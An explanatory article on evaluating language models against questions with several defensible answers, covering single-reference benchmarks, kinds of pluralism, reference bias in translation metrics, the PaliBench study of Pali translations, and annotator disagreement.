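# Evaluating language models on questions with more than one defensible answer, across languages and interpretive traditions

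## What a reference answer is and what makes a question contested

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text and produces new text, usually in reply to a typed request called a prompt. Researchers judge these models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. A typical benchmark has one accepted answer for each question. This works well for arithmetic but poorly for questions about how a city should share out its streets, how old a town is or what a line of scripture means, because informed people, and sometimes whole schools of scholars, defend different answers. To evaluate a model on such questions, someone has to decide which answers are defensible, ask each question in more than one language, check which of the defensible answers appear in the replies, and judge whether a change in the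 answers between languages is a fault.

### How a benchmark works

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, illustrates the usual procedure. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, each with a reference answer, which is the answer the test treats as correct. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its reference answer is Michio Sugeno. The tester prompts the model with each question and stores the reply. An automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, then compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

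The simplest score is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly. Wei and colleagues also calculate the percentage correct among the questions the model attempted, and take the harmonic mean of the two. A model that attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right would score 40% on the first measure, 80% on the second and about 53% on the mean. Wrong guesses and skipping questions it could have answered correctly both lower the mean.

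SimpleQA is a single-reference benchmark, with exactly one reference answer for each question, and much of the work of building it went into making that possible. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right; they had to ask which city or which company. A second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned successor from Google, went further, cutting 101 of 1,218 remaining questions at one stage of filtering because they were clearly ambiguous or because sources pointed to more than one distinct answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also requires its questions on stored knowledge to have "only one distinct, correct answer". This condition is sensible for measuring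 recall of plain facts, but a high score on such a test doesn't show how a model behaves when sources disagree.

The grading rule rests on the same assumption. Under SimpleQA's grading guide, a reply is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging. This is fair for a question about a football match, such as the guide's example of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that names Wout Weghorst passes, but one that also names Virgil van Dijk fails.

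Some evaluations don't use reference answers. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) describes how Chatbot Arena users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and how those votes contribute to a ranking. The voters' preferences replace the reference answer, so the ranking depends on who votes.

### How a model can come to favour one answer

A model acquires its habits in two stages, and either can bias it. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error (Türkoğlu 2026, *Large Language Models*). The text is split very unevenly among many languages. English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers widely use for training, but for only 18.5% of the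 world's speakers; for Arabic the shares are 0.7% and 4.1% (Wilson, Mair and colleagues 2026, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*). The share of English in the text models are actually trained on is probably even higher. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the mix of languages in the training data by having models with publicly available weights generate text at random and looking at which languages they produced.

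In the second stage, people rank alternative replies, and developers train the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. Türkoğlu notes that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, learned from about 40 mostly English-speaking raters. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that the method implicitly fits a model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. A model may therefore present an answer that dominates English-language writing, or that pleases a particular group of raters, as the only answer. A prompt in another language may produce a different one. Evaluators need to measure whether either happens with a given model and question, because they can't tell from the make-up of the training data alone.

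### Contested questions, readings and traditions

A contested question has at least two defensible answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call it *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree. Contested questions have reasonable answers but no established correct one. Borderline cases need firmer criteria, since "significant swaths" could mean a tenth of a population or a third.

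*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) helps explain why some disagreements persist. Gallie observed that people in an ordinary dispute assume they agree on how to use the concept in question. Two people arguing over whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, so inspecting the paint could settle the argument. If they argue over whether the picture is a work of art, they may not agree on what "work of art" means, and inspecting the picture won't help.

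A question can have two right answers without being contested. "Where did the Obamas meet?" can be answered with "in Chicago" or "at a law firm", but both are true together, and wording the question more precisely removes the difficulty. Rewording a contested question tends to favor one side.

A reading is one of the competing answers to a contested question, or one interpretation of a text, in a form that others can recognise.

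- A question of value: should a city expand its car-free streets? Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this as an illustration and give three readings: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the current access for cars.
- A disputed fact: how old is Sonsón, a town in Colombia? One reading counts from the official founding of the municipality, a date that Zahra and colleagues found among SimpleQA's questions. Another starts from histories of the place that precede the municipality. An evaluator can narrow the question to the official date, but that picks one account of the town and leaves the other outside the test.
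- A passage of scripture: whom does Isaiah 7:14 describe? The Hebrew speaks of an *almah* who will bear a son. Jewish translators commonly write "young woman"; the King James Bible has "virgin", a reading that Christians connect with the birth of Jesus.

The readings in the third example, unlike those in the others, have long histories, a pattern familiar to literary scholars. Fish (1976), in *Interpreting the Variorum*, surveyed commentary on Milton and found that critics as much as 270 years apart had taken sides over the same disputed passages, such as the "two-handed engine" in the poem *Lycidas*. Fish later argued that meanings belong to "interpretive communities" rather than to fixed texts or independent readers. The reference entry *Interpretive Community* describes these communities as alliances of readers who share strategies for working out what a text means and who often don't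 know they belong to one.

An evaluator doesn't have to accept Fish's view of where meaning resides to make use of the fact that readings cluster and that the clusters have recognisable sources. An interpretive tradition is a community with shared texts, methods and authorities that produces characteristic readings, such as a school of Islamic law or a line of Bible translators. Evaluators can look to these traditions for the range of answers to a contested question. A list of opinions on Isaiah drawn from the commentaries that Jews and Christians use is much more credible than one an evaluator invents.

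The reference set is the list of readings that an evaluation accepts as defensible for one question. It might contain three readings for the streets example and two for the verse. A single-reference benchmark is the limiting case, in which each set contains only one reading.

The human reference is the group of people whose judgement determines the list. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups within them. The choice matters because residents of a city centre and commuters from its suburbs could produce different reference sets for the streets question, or the same answers in very different proportions.

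### Three kinds of pluralism

Even with a reference set, it is still unclear whether a model should give every reading, adopt whichever one the user requests, or answer as the public would. Sorensen and colleagues named and defined each of these aims. The streets question shows how much they differ.

Overton pluralism requires one answer to set out the whole range of defensible readings. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, a model M is Overton-pluralistic when its output M(x) equals W(x). For the streets, the reply has to present broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and the status quo. It fails if it argues only for broad expansion, restates that position in three different wordings, or adds a proposal that nobody in the human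 reference would defend. The weak point is the choice of W(x). If the evaluator includes too much, a model earns credit for false balance, which presents a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could report how much support each answer has, though they add that the models of 2024 struggled to do so.

With steerable pluralism, the user or developer names a perspective *a*, which can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and the model answers faithfully from it. The output M(x, a) must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. Suppose a user asks the model to give priority to access for people with limited mobility. A faithful reply might well end in exemptions for disabled drivers, but it could also favour a broad expansion of car-free streets because they are easier to cross in a wheelchair. Either conclusion is faithful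 if it follows from the stated priority. A reply fails if it mentions wheelchairs once and then repeats the model's usual advice, or if it caricatures disabled residents as all wanting the same thing. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model that changes its answer when the condition changes has shown only that it is responsive, and that the evaluator needs separate evidence that the new answer is faithful.

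Sources differ on whether this second kind, steerable pluralism, includes personalisation, which means fitting a model to one user's values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because correctly guessing one person's preferences is not evidence that a model represents disagreement among many people. Their view is more useful for questions about traditions, since an evaluator can check an answer against a tradition's texts and with its members.

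Distributional pluralism requires a model, across many replies, to give each answer about as often as a stated population does. In symbols, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who give it. Suppose 50% of a city's residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. If a tester asks the question 100 times, about 50, 30 and 20 of the replies should take those positions. A model that recommends broad expansion all 100 times fails, even though it always sides with the largest group. The same replies would earn a different score in a city with other proportions. This kind of pluralism therefore needs survey data, which often do not exist for open-ended questions, and a named population, which is awkward for a model used worldwide. A model that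 meets this standard also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the evaluator first rules out unreasonable answers.

A model that achieves one of these aims may still fail at the others, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can always satisfy all three. A model that lists the three positions every time fully meets the Overton standard but misses the distributional one, because few residents would answer a pollster with a survey of the debate. A model that commits to one position per reply, in proportions of 50, 30 and 20 percent, matches the distribution exactly, but a user who asks once sees only one position and isn't told about the other two.

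Steering is a separate ability. A model can summarise the case for exemptions in a sentence and still be unable to argue from it when a user asks. A hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani shows that a model can match the overall distribution of answers and still steer badly. Two groups of equal size face a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that reverses the groups, answering yes 20% of the time for the first and 80% for the second, still answers yes 50% of the time overall, the same as the whole population.

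Which kind of pluralism a model needs depends on its use. A tool that briefs a citizens' assembly should show the range of views, while one that simulates an opinion poll should match the share of people who hold each view. If a law student asks for one school's position, the model should state that position accurately. Calling a model "pluralistic" is too vague to test without saying which kind of pluralism is meant and according to whom.

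### The order of an evaluation

Scoring against several readings is worth the extra work only if scoring against one causes errors that matter.

1. The evaluator decides whether the question really has more than one defensible answer, and sets aside those that are merely vague.
2. The evaluator collects the readings into a reference set and records whose judgements fixed it.
3. Translators turn the question into parallel questions, one question in several languages with its content as constant as possible. The tester puts each to the model many times and adds prompt variants, which are rewordings or reorderings that should not change the meaning.
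4. Human graders or an automated judge match the replies to the reference set. The match yields coverage, the share of the reference set that appears in an answer, and validity, the share of the views in the answer that belong to the reference set.
5. The evaluator measures how much the answers change with the language, and compares that with the change that prompt variants cause within a single language.
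6. For any difference that remains, the evaluator looks for the cause and judges whether it is a fault. A translation may have altered the question, or the model may have adapted reasonably to its likely readers.
7. Developers who want one model to set out several traditions try a method for it, and the evaluator repeats the measurements to see whether it worked.

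## What goes wrong when answers are scored against one reading

Suppose a test has thirty contested questions, each with three defensible readings. Reading A always comes from one school of commentary, B from a second and C from a third. The answer key contains only reading A. Model 1 answers A every time. Model 2 gives A, B and C ten times each. Model 3 gives A eighteen times and answers the other twelve questions with something none of the schools would defend.

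On this key, Model 1 scores 100%, Model 2 scores 33% and Model 3 scores 60%. Model 3 ranks above Model 2 even though twelve of its answers have no support, while all thirty of Model 2's are supported. This happens because an invented answer and the considered view of another school both get zero.

| Model | Its thirty answers | Key holds only A | Key holds only B | Any defensible reading accepted |
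|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 10 A, 10 B, 10 C | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Model 3 | 18 A, 12 unsupported | 60% | 0% | 60% |

If the evaluator had picked school B's readings instead, the same answers would have put Model 2 first with 33% and given the other two models 0%. A score against one reading depends on both how often a model is right and how often its answers match the reading of the school that supplied the key, and the two can't be separated using the percentage alone.

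If the evaluator accepts any defensible reading, Model 3 correctly ranks last. But Models 1 and 2 now tie at 100%, even though someone who relied on Model 1 for all thirty questions would never come across schools B and C. To tell these two models apart, the evaluator has to record which reading each answer gave, as well as whether it was acceptable.

Machine translation tests are a good place to look for this failure. Almost any sentence has several good translations, but a test usually includes only one, and researchers have argued about the consequences for more than twenty years.

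### Why closeness to the reference raises the score

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed judging a machine translation by its closeness to professional human ones. Their metric counts how many of the translation's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so "the" repeated seven times scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". The score is the geometric mean of the four proportions p₁ to p₄, multiplied by a penalty for translations that are too short:

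BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Here c is the length of the machine's text and r that of the references.

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) gives an example of how much a translation's score can depend on the reference. A system translated a Chinese sentence as "But all this is beyond the control of you." One professional translator had written "But all this is beyond your control", and another "But you can't choose that." Six of the system's nine words and four of its eight word pairs match the first translation, but only two words and no pairs match the second.

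People who grade against a reference make a similar mistake. Fomicheva and Specia had twenty graders, in four groups, rate 100 machine translations on a five-point scale. Each group compared them with a different professional translation, and the groups' average ratings ran from 1.98 to 2.74. For the sentence above, graders who saw "beyond your control" gave 3.4 on average, while the other three groups gave between 2.0 and 2.8. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary text, because they picked sentences whose similarity to the four references varied most. Some of the gap between groups could also come from the graders themselves, though graders with the same reference agreed with each other slightly more than graders with different ones.

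Learned metrics remove the dependence on exact words. COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, introduced, is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give. It first converts the source sentence, the machine's translation and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. With s, h and r for the three embeddings, the main version then feeds this combination into a small network:

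[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The last item is the difference between the translation and the reference, and the network can learn during training that a large difference goes with a low rating. Rei and colleagues left out the raw source embedding because they expected the reference to carry the most important information. In another version of COMET, the score depends directly on distance and falls as the translation gets farther from the source and the reference.

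A learned metric tends to penalise differences in wording much less than differences in meaning. This is right for a news report, but defensible translations of a contested passage differ in meaning too, and the metric cannot detect that the reference reflects only one reading.

The reference may also be worse than the translation it is used to measure. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines expert error annotations from WMT, an annual translation competition. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine system beat it in all three pairs. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one error. When Kim and colleagues put wrong names into the references, the metrics they tested changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems.

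### Earlier attempts with several references

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to compare a translation with more than one reference and count a match with any of them. According to Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, researchers rarely used it that way. Their experiment on English news translated into Czech supports the original design. They measured how closely automatic metrics agreed with people in ranking translations of the same sentence, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The best single reference gave 0.154 on average across the metrics, and averaging the scores from four references gave 0.166. The benefit levelled off at about seven references. More expensive references weren't always better. Translation scholars produced the most careful set, but it did slightly worse than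 an ordinary professional one, apparently because the scholars had restructured the sentences more freely.

Using several references has also worked outside translation. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) reports that adding four human-written replies to the original reference brought every metric closer to human ratings of chatbot responses.

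But extra references don't help if they all share the same bias. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) compared BLEU scores with human judgements of 22 English-to-German systems. BLEU's agreement with the human judgements was 0.72 using the competition's own reference, 0.76 using a newly commissioned one, and 0.75 using both. This is probably because human translators tend to follow the word order of the source, so a second translation repeats the bias of the first.

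The same researchers then asked linguists to reword the references as much as possible without changing the meaning, and tested three systems that people had rated 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. With the original reference, their BLEU scores were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which puts the worst system first. With the reworded reference, the scores were much lower, at 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, but their order matches the human ranking. This implies that, for texts with rival interpretations, references from five translators of one school may be little better than a reference from one, whereas a single translator from another school could change the result.

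### PaliBench

*PaliBench* (Metzger and Phophichit, 2026) is the fullest test of these ideas on an interpretive tradition. Pali is the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, and three monks, Bhikkhu Sujato, Bhikkhu Thanissaro and Bhikkhu Bodhi, have each published English translations of large parts of the Buddha's discourses. Sujato writes plain modern English, Thanissaro keeps more traditional terms, and Bodhi's style is academic. Their differences go beyond style. For *bhikkhu*, a member of the Buddhist order, Sujato uses "mendicant", Thanissaro uses "monk", and Bodhi keeps the Pali word. Metzger and Phophichit describe Sujato's choice as an argument about how to make the term clear to modern readers without adding associations from other religions.

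The source material was 380 texts containing 4,003 passages. Only Sujato's version came divided into numbered segments, so GPT-5-mini extracted the matching English for each Pali segment from the other two. It found a match for 94.1% of segments in both. A program then searched for every extract in the translator's original file, to catch anything the model had made up. About 95% of the extracts were there word for word or with trivial changes, such as different quotation marks. Most of the rest were legitimate expansions of passages the translator had abbreviated, and only 0.2% of the extracts looked suspicious.

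Metzger and Phophichit next removed passages with missing segments, failed checks or internal duplication, and any with a translation under 100 characters long. They also removed passages where two translations were at least 90% alike, which suggested a copying error, or where the longest translation was more than twice the length of the shortest. This left 1,874 passages. Because the canon is very repetitive, they then dropped 174 near-duplicates, leaving 1,700. The length-ratio rule, which affected 775 passages, may have removed some real disagreement along with the faulty extracts, for instance where one translator spells out what another states briefly.

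Ten models translated all the passages in January and February 2026, without examples or surrounding context. The main score is the embedding similarity between the model's translation and the nearest of the three human versions. A second measure, normalised drift, is the translation's distance from the average of the three human embeddings, divided by the human versions' own average distance from that point. A drift of 1 means the model's translation is about as far from that point as the human versions are, and Metzger and Phophichit count anything above 2 as an outlier. They also report BLEU, COMET, length, and chrF++, which compares short runs of characters.

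| Model | Similarity to nearest translator | Outliers | Nearest to Bodhi | Nearest to Sujato | Nearest to Thanissaro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.946 | 3.4% | 44.5% | 42.1% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.944 | 3.9% | 69.1% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.940 | 5.5% | 39.4% | 48.6% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.939 | 6.7% | 73.5% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.934 | 7.9% | 72.4% | 9.3% | 18.4% |
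| GPT-5.2 | 0.933 | 7.5% | 69.8% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.920 | 15.0% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.918 | 19.1% | 71.4% | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.915 | 18.1% | 64.0% | 12.6% | 23.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.888 | 40.3% | 62.6% | 13.5% | 23.8% |

The best models appear closer to a human translator than the translators are to one another (average similarity between pairs of translators ranges from 0.859 to 0.891). This comparison favors the models because each of their scores is the best of three. The translations are also free online, so a model may have seen them in training and be partly repeating them.

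The ranking hardly depends on the metric. Embedding similarity and chrF++ put all ten models in the same order, BLEU swaps only GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and COMET swaps three pairs of neighbours. Length is the exception, as LLaMA comes second for matching the length of the references and last on everything else. Metzger and Phophichit take the agreement as evidence that the models really differ in their command of Pali. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all these metrics compare the models with the same three translators, so any bias in the choice of translators would affect every metric.

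#### The pull towards one translator

For eight of the ten models, Bodhi's version was the nearest in roughly 63% to 74% of passages. These models may have absorbed Bodhi's way of reading the canon, but the result could also arise because his translation is, on average, the closest of the three to their centre. A model that blended all three would end up nearest to Bodhi without preferring any of his readings. Metzger and Phophichit acknowledge this when they present the figures, but later write that the pattern is "likely not merely" such an effect and may show models converging on the most conservative and academic translation available.

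The evidence doesn't settle whether the models lean towards Bodhi or only appear to because of averaging. Claude Opus 4.5 is nearest to Sujato more often than to Bodhi, and Gemini 3 Pro is split almost evenly between them. Good translations evidently don't have to be nearest to Bodhi's, but this doesn't explain the other eight models' results. A simple check would be to average the three human embeddings for each passage and count how often Bodhi is nearest to that average. If the answer is about 70%, averaging alone could account for the result; if it is much lower, the models are leaning towards Bodhi.

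Embeddings are also poor at detecting which reading a model has adopted. Metzger and Phophichit chose them partly because they represent "monks" and "mendicants" as nearly identical, yet both researchers regard that kind of word choice as an interpretive argument. A translation could be close to Bodhi's overall and still use Sujato's rendering of the one disputed word in the passage. Counting how each model renders a list of contested terms would be more informative.

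Under either explanation, readers of texts that no human has yet translated would get only one voice where a human tradition would have offered several, unless developers find a way to counter this. The benchmark's main score gives developers no incentive to try. It improves on a test with Bodhi's version as its only key, because it doesn't penalise a model for following Sujato. But a model that imitated Bodhi in every passage would still get full marks, as Model 1 does when any defensible reading counts.

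#### Distance is not error

PaliBench had no human graders, so it couldn't establish whether translations far from all three references were wrong. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) examined this using four newer models and the same 1,700 passages. Three automated judges labeled each of the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 as a valid variation, a minor error or a major error. They accepted 865 (72%). They accepted 80% of the translations with a drift between 1.5 and 2.0, but found major errors in more than half of those above 3.0. These acceptance rates are probably somewhat too high, because the judges missed about half of all errors in a sample that one of the researchers graded by hand, though they caught two thirds of the major ones.

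Two verses show why distance can't replace judgement. In one, the daughters of Māra, the tempter of Buddhist legend, offer to tie up the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. A model had them threaten to tie up Māra himself, a serious mistake with a drift of 2.48. In the other, a monk explains why he begs for food rather than first enjoying life's pleasures. A model's terse version had a drift of 4.67, but the judges and the researcher all accepted it. Drift is a ratio, so a small departure gets a high score wherever the three translators agree closely.

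Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations were closest to the references on average, but they weren't clearly the most accurate. The panel found major errors in 7.0% of the Gemini translations it examined and 4.0% of the GPT-5.5 translations, a difference small enough to be chance.

### The case for a single key

A benchmark designer could accept all of this and still prefer one reference answer per question. It costs little, anyone can rerun the test, and often the only aim is to rank systems. The paper that introduced BLEU supports this choice. Papineni and colleagues had four reference translations for each of 40 news stories. When they used only one per story, chosen at random, the ranking of their five translators (three machines and two humans) didn't change. Zouhar and Bojar cite a similar result from 2013, that 3,000 sentences with one reference each can be as good as 100 to 200 sentences with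 six or seven. Enough questions can therefore make up for having only one answer to each, though this doesn't save money, because the larger test needs 3,000 translations and the smaller needs at most 1,400.

PaliBench supports the designer when the systems are far apart. LLaMA produced outliers in 40.3% of passages and Gemini 3 Pro in 3.4%, and a different choice of translator is very unlikely to reverse that order. PaliBench also shows how hard it is to use several translations. It needed three complete ones, which few texts have, and fewer than half the passages were usable after checking and filtering.

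PaliBench doesn't show that one reference translator is enough to rank systems that are close together, because all its rankings pool three translators. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 are almost tied, at 0.940 and 0.939, but Claude's translations are most often nearest to Sujato's and DeepSeek's to Bodhi's. DeepSeek might well come out ahead if Bodhi were the only reference, and Claude might if Sujato were. Metzger and Phophichit calculated COMET separately for each translator, so publishing three rankings side by side would take little extra work. High overall agreement doesn't show that close systems are ranked correctly. As Freitag and colleagues point out, when systems range from poor to excellent, any metric that can separate the extremes will seem to rank well, even if it puts the best systems in the wrong order.

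Adding questions doesn't solve the problem when the answer key always follows the same reading. With 3,000 questions instead of 30, and answers in the same proportions, the three models at the start would still score 100%, 33% and 60%. A larger sample averages out chance differences in wording, but not a consistent preference. Papineni and colleagues saw this, and recommended using one reference translation per sentence only if the translations were "not all from the same translator". An answer key drawn from one school of interpretation doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a key to disputed facts drawn from one country's textbooks.

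An easy compromise follows from their advice. The evaluator keeps one reference answer per question but picks the school it comes from at random each time. Models 1 and 2 would then score about 33% each and Model 3 about 20%, the same ranking as when the evaluator accepts any defensible reading. The percentages mean little in themselves, and the one-sided model would still tie with the varied one, but the model that invents answers would no longer beat the one that doesn't.

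Another option is to grade without an answer key. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had language models grade Pali translations against the source text alone. In a sample of 3,000 translations, the 10% these graders rated riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors found by language models that could consult a reference translation. In *MITRA-zh-eval*, a study of Buddhist Chinese, scores from a language model also matched five specialists' ratings better than BLEU and two other standard metrics did. In Metzger's tests, the method worked clearly better when the judges were stronger than the models they graded. It also leaves the decision about what is defensible to a judge that may be biased toward one reading, rather than to a published key that anyone can inspect.

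## Deciding whether a question has more than one defensible answer

An evaluator has to find out why people disagree about a question before listing its readings. If they disagree only because some of them misread the question, accepting several answers is a mistake. Much of the relevant research is about annotators, the people who label the examples that developers use to train and test language models.

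### Disagreement between annotators

Developers often have several annotators label the same example, then keep the majority's label and discard the rest. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term human label variation for disagreement that isn't error. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish this variation from error by its cause. Errors have invalid causes, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, and clearer guidelines can often prevent them. Variation comes from real ambiguity or differences in judgement, which no guideline will remove. Researchers long treated all disagreement as noise, and later began to treat it as a signal that could make models more robust. Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve human label variation for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself), because it records differences in human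 values.

Xu and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two collections of human preferences between model replies, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error. Yet major public collections give only one label per example, either from a single annotator or by combining several annotators' labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) found that automated judges and the standard way of training models on preferences also fail to account for such disagreement.

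Annotators disagree even on tasks that look objective, such as visual entailment, where they decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new labels per example for a set of examples that originally had one label each. The new majority differed from the original label for 17% of the examples first marked as contradiction, 29% of those marked neutral and 31% of those marked as support. These differences show how much a single label can depend on who gave it. They don't prove the original labels wrong, since five other people might have produced a different majority.

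Much of this variation seems stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that annotators differ in how often they choose each label and whom they tend to agree with. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the difficulty of an item from each annotator's general leaning and from the tendency of particular pairs of annotators to agree or disagree. In its case study, item difficulty alone couldn't explain the disagreement, because the leanings and pairings were consistent. *PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) found that people's education and experience of toxic content help explain who disagrees with whom about how harmful a prompt is. But *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that demographic groups don't fully explain the differences between individual annotators.

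Stability is an imperfect sign of real variation, because someone who has misunderstood an instruction may misapply it every time. An evaluator also needs to know people's reasons for their answers.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, classify conflicts by whether they occur in web texts, annotators' labels or models' replies. For scoring, the cause of a conflict matters more than where it occurs. To find the cause, an evaluator can ask about ten people from different backgrounds for an answer, a one-sentence reason and any source they rely on, then show them their answers again a few days later. The evaluator then checks for the causes below in order, because a slip or a vague word can look like a clash of values until someone asks about it.

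| Cause | How it shows | How to score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by annotators | People withdraw their answers when they see them again or try to explain them | Correct the key and keep one reference answer |
| Ambiguous wording | People accept each other's answers once they know how each took the question | Reword the question; failing that, accept the right answer to each sense |
| Disputed fact | People agree on what the question asks but rely on conflicting sources or authorities | Give credit for reporting the dispute and the main answers to it |
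| Conflicting values | People accept the same facts and still disagree, often with the same allies on related questions | Compare the reply with a reference set of positions, or many replies with survey shares if the aim is to match a population |
| Different interpretations of a shared text | People cite the same words for opposite conclusions and follow different methods or authorities | Use a reference set that ties each reading to its tradition, and check that the model attributes them correctly |

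Mistakes and ambiguous wording should be fixed in the test itself. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of questions drawn from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited public database of facts. The auditors corrected wrong answers in the key and added qualifiers to ambiguous names, as in "the town of Putnam in Connecticut". When a question had several correct answers, such as the three founders of the Cinémathèque de Tanger, they accepted any of them.

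A disagreement about what a word means can easily look like a disagreement about facts. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (2025) reports a test in which nine models checked 250 Wikidata statements against matching Wikipedia summaries. On average, the models rejected 24.6% of the statements. Differences over what a word meant affected 9.7% of all the statements, or about two fifths of those rejected. An evaluator who counted every rejection as a factual dispute would greatly overstate the number of factual disputes.

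Wikipedia's edit history can help identify disputed facts. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) searches controversial articles for edits that the next edit undid. If the two versions differ by only one word, the two words may be rival answers. The method excludes edits by anonymous users, which are more likely to be vandalism, and swaps that only paraphrase. Someone still has to check the remaining pairs, since an editor with an account can also undo a correct statement.

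When a question has more than one defensible answer, its answer key can list more than one. A question in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth according to two sets of sources, and its key lists both 26 and 27 August 1910. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) requires a model to give all the valid answers and also identify which pairs of them conflict. The eight models in that study handled conflicts poorly.

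Some test designers prefer to remove disputed facts. Wikidata lists Loaita Cay, an islet in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it, and the auditors in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* recommended dropping the question about it. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to test how much a model has memorised, but an evaluation of contested questions should keep it.

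People often defend a value with a factual claim, so it helps to ask what would change their minds. A shopkeeper might oppose car-free streets, saying that they hurt trade. If proof that trade rises would change the shopkeeper's mind, the disagreement is about a fact; otherwise, the real objection is probably something else, such as a belief that people should be free to drive where they like.

People reading the same text can disagree even about what a piece of evidence supports. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, Fish compares two critics of William Blake's poem "The Tyger". Kathleen Raine took the word "forests" to refer to the fallen natural world and concluded that the tiger is evil. E. D. Hirsch thought the same word suggested tall, straight, orderly forms, and read the poem as a celebration of the tiger. Rereading the line won't settle their disagreement, because each critic's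 view of the whole poem determines what the word is evidence for.

A question can mix several kinds of disagreement. For example, a question about Isaiah 7:14 may involve both whether *almah* could mean "virgin" in ancient Hebrew, which is largely a question of fact on which linguists can bring evidence, and whether the verse refers to Jesus, which is a question of interpretation. It is best to split such questions and score the parts separately.

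### The factual pluralism benchmark

Research on pluralism in language models has mostly dealt with values and preferences. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (2026), Fane and Surdeanu extend it to facts. They argue that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose sources and authorities one recognises. They tested four models on a benchmark of 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, and none reliably acknowledged that the claims were in dispute. Reasoning mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it replies, worsened performance overall.

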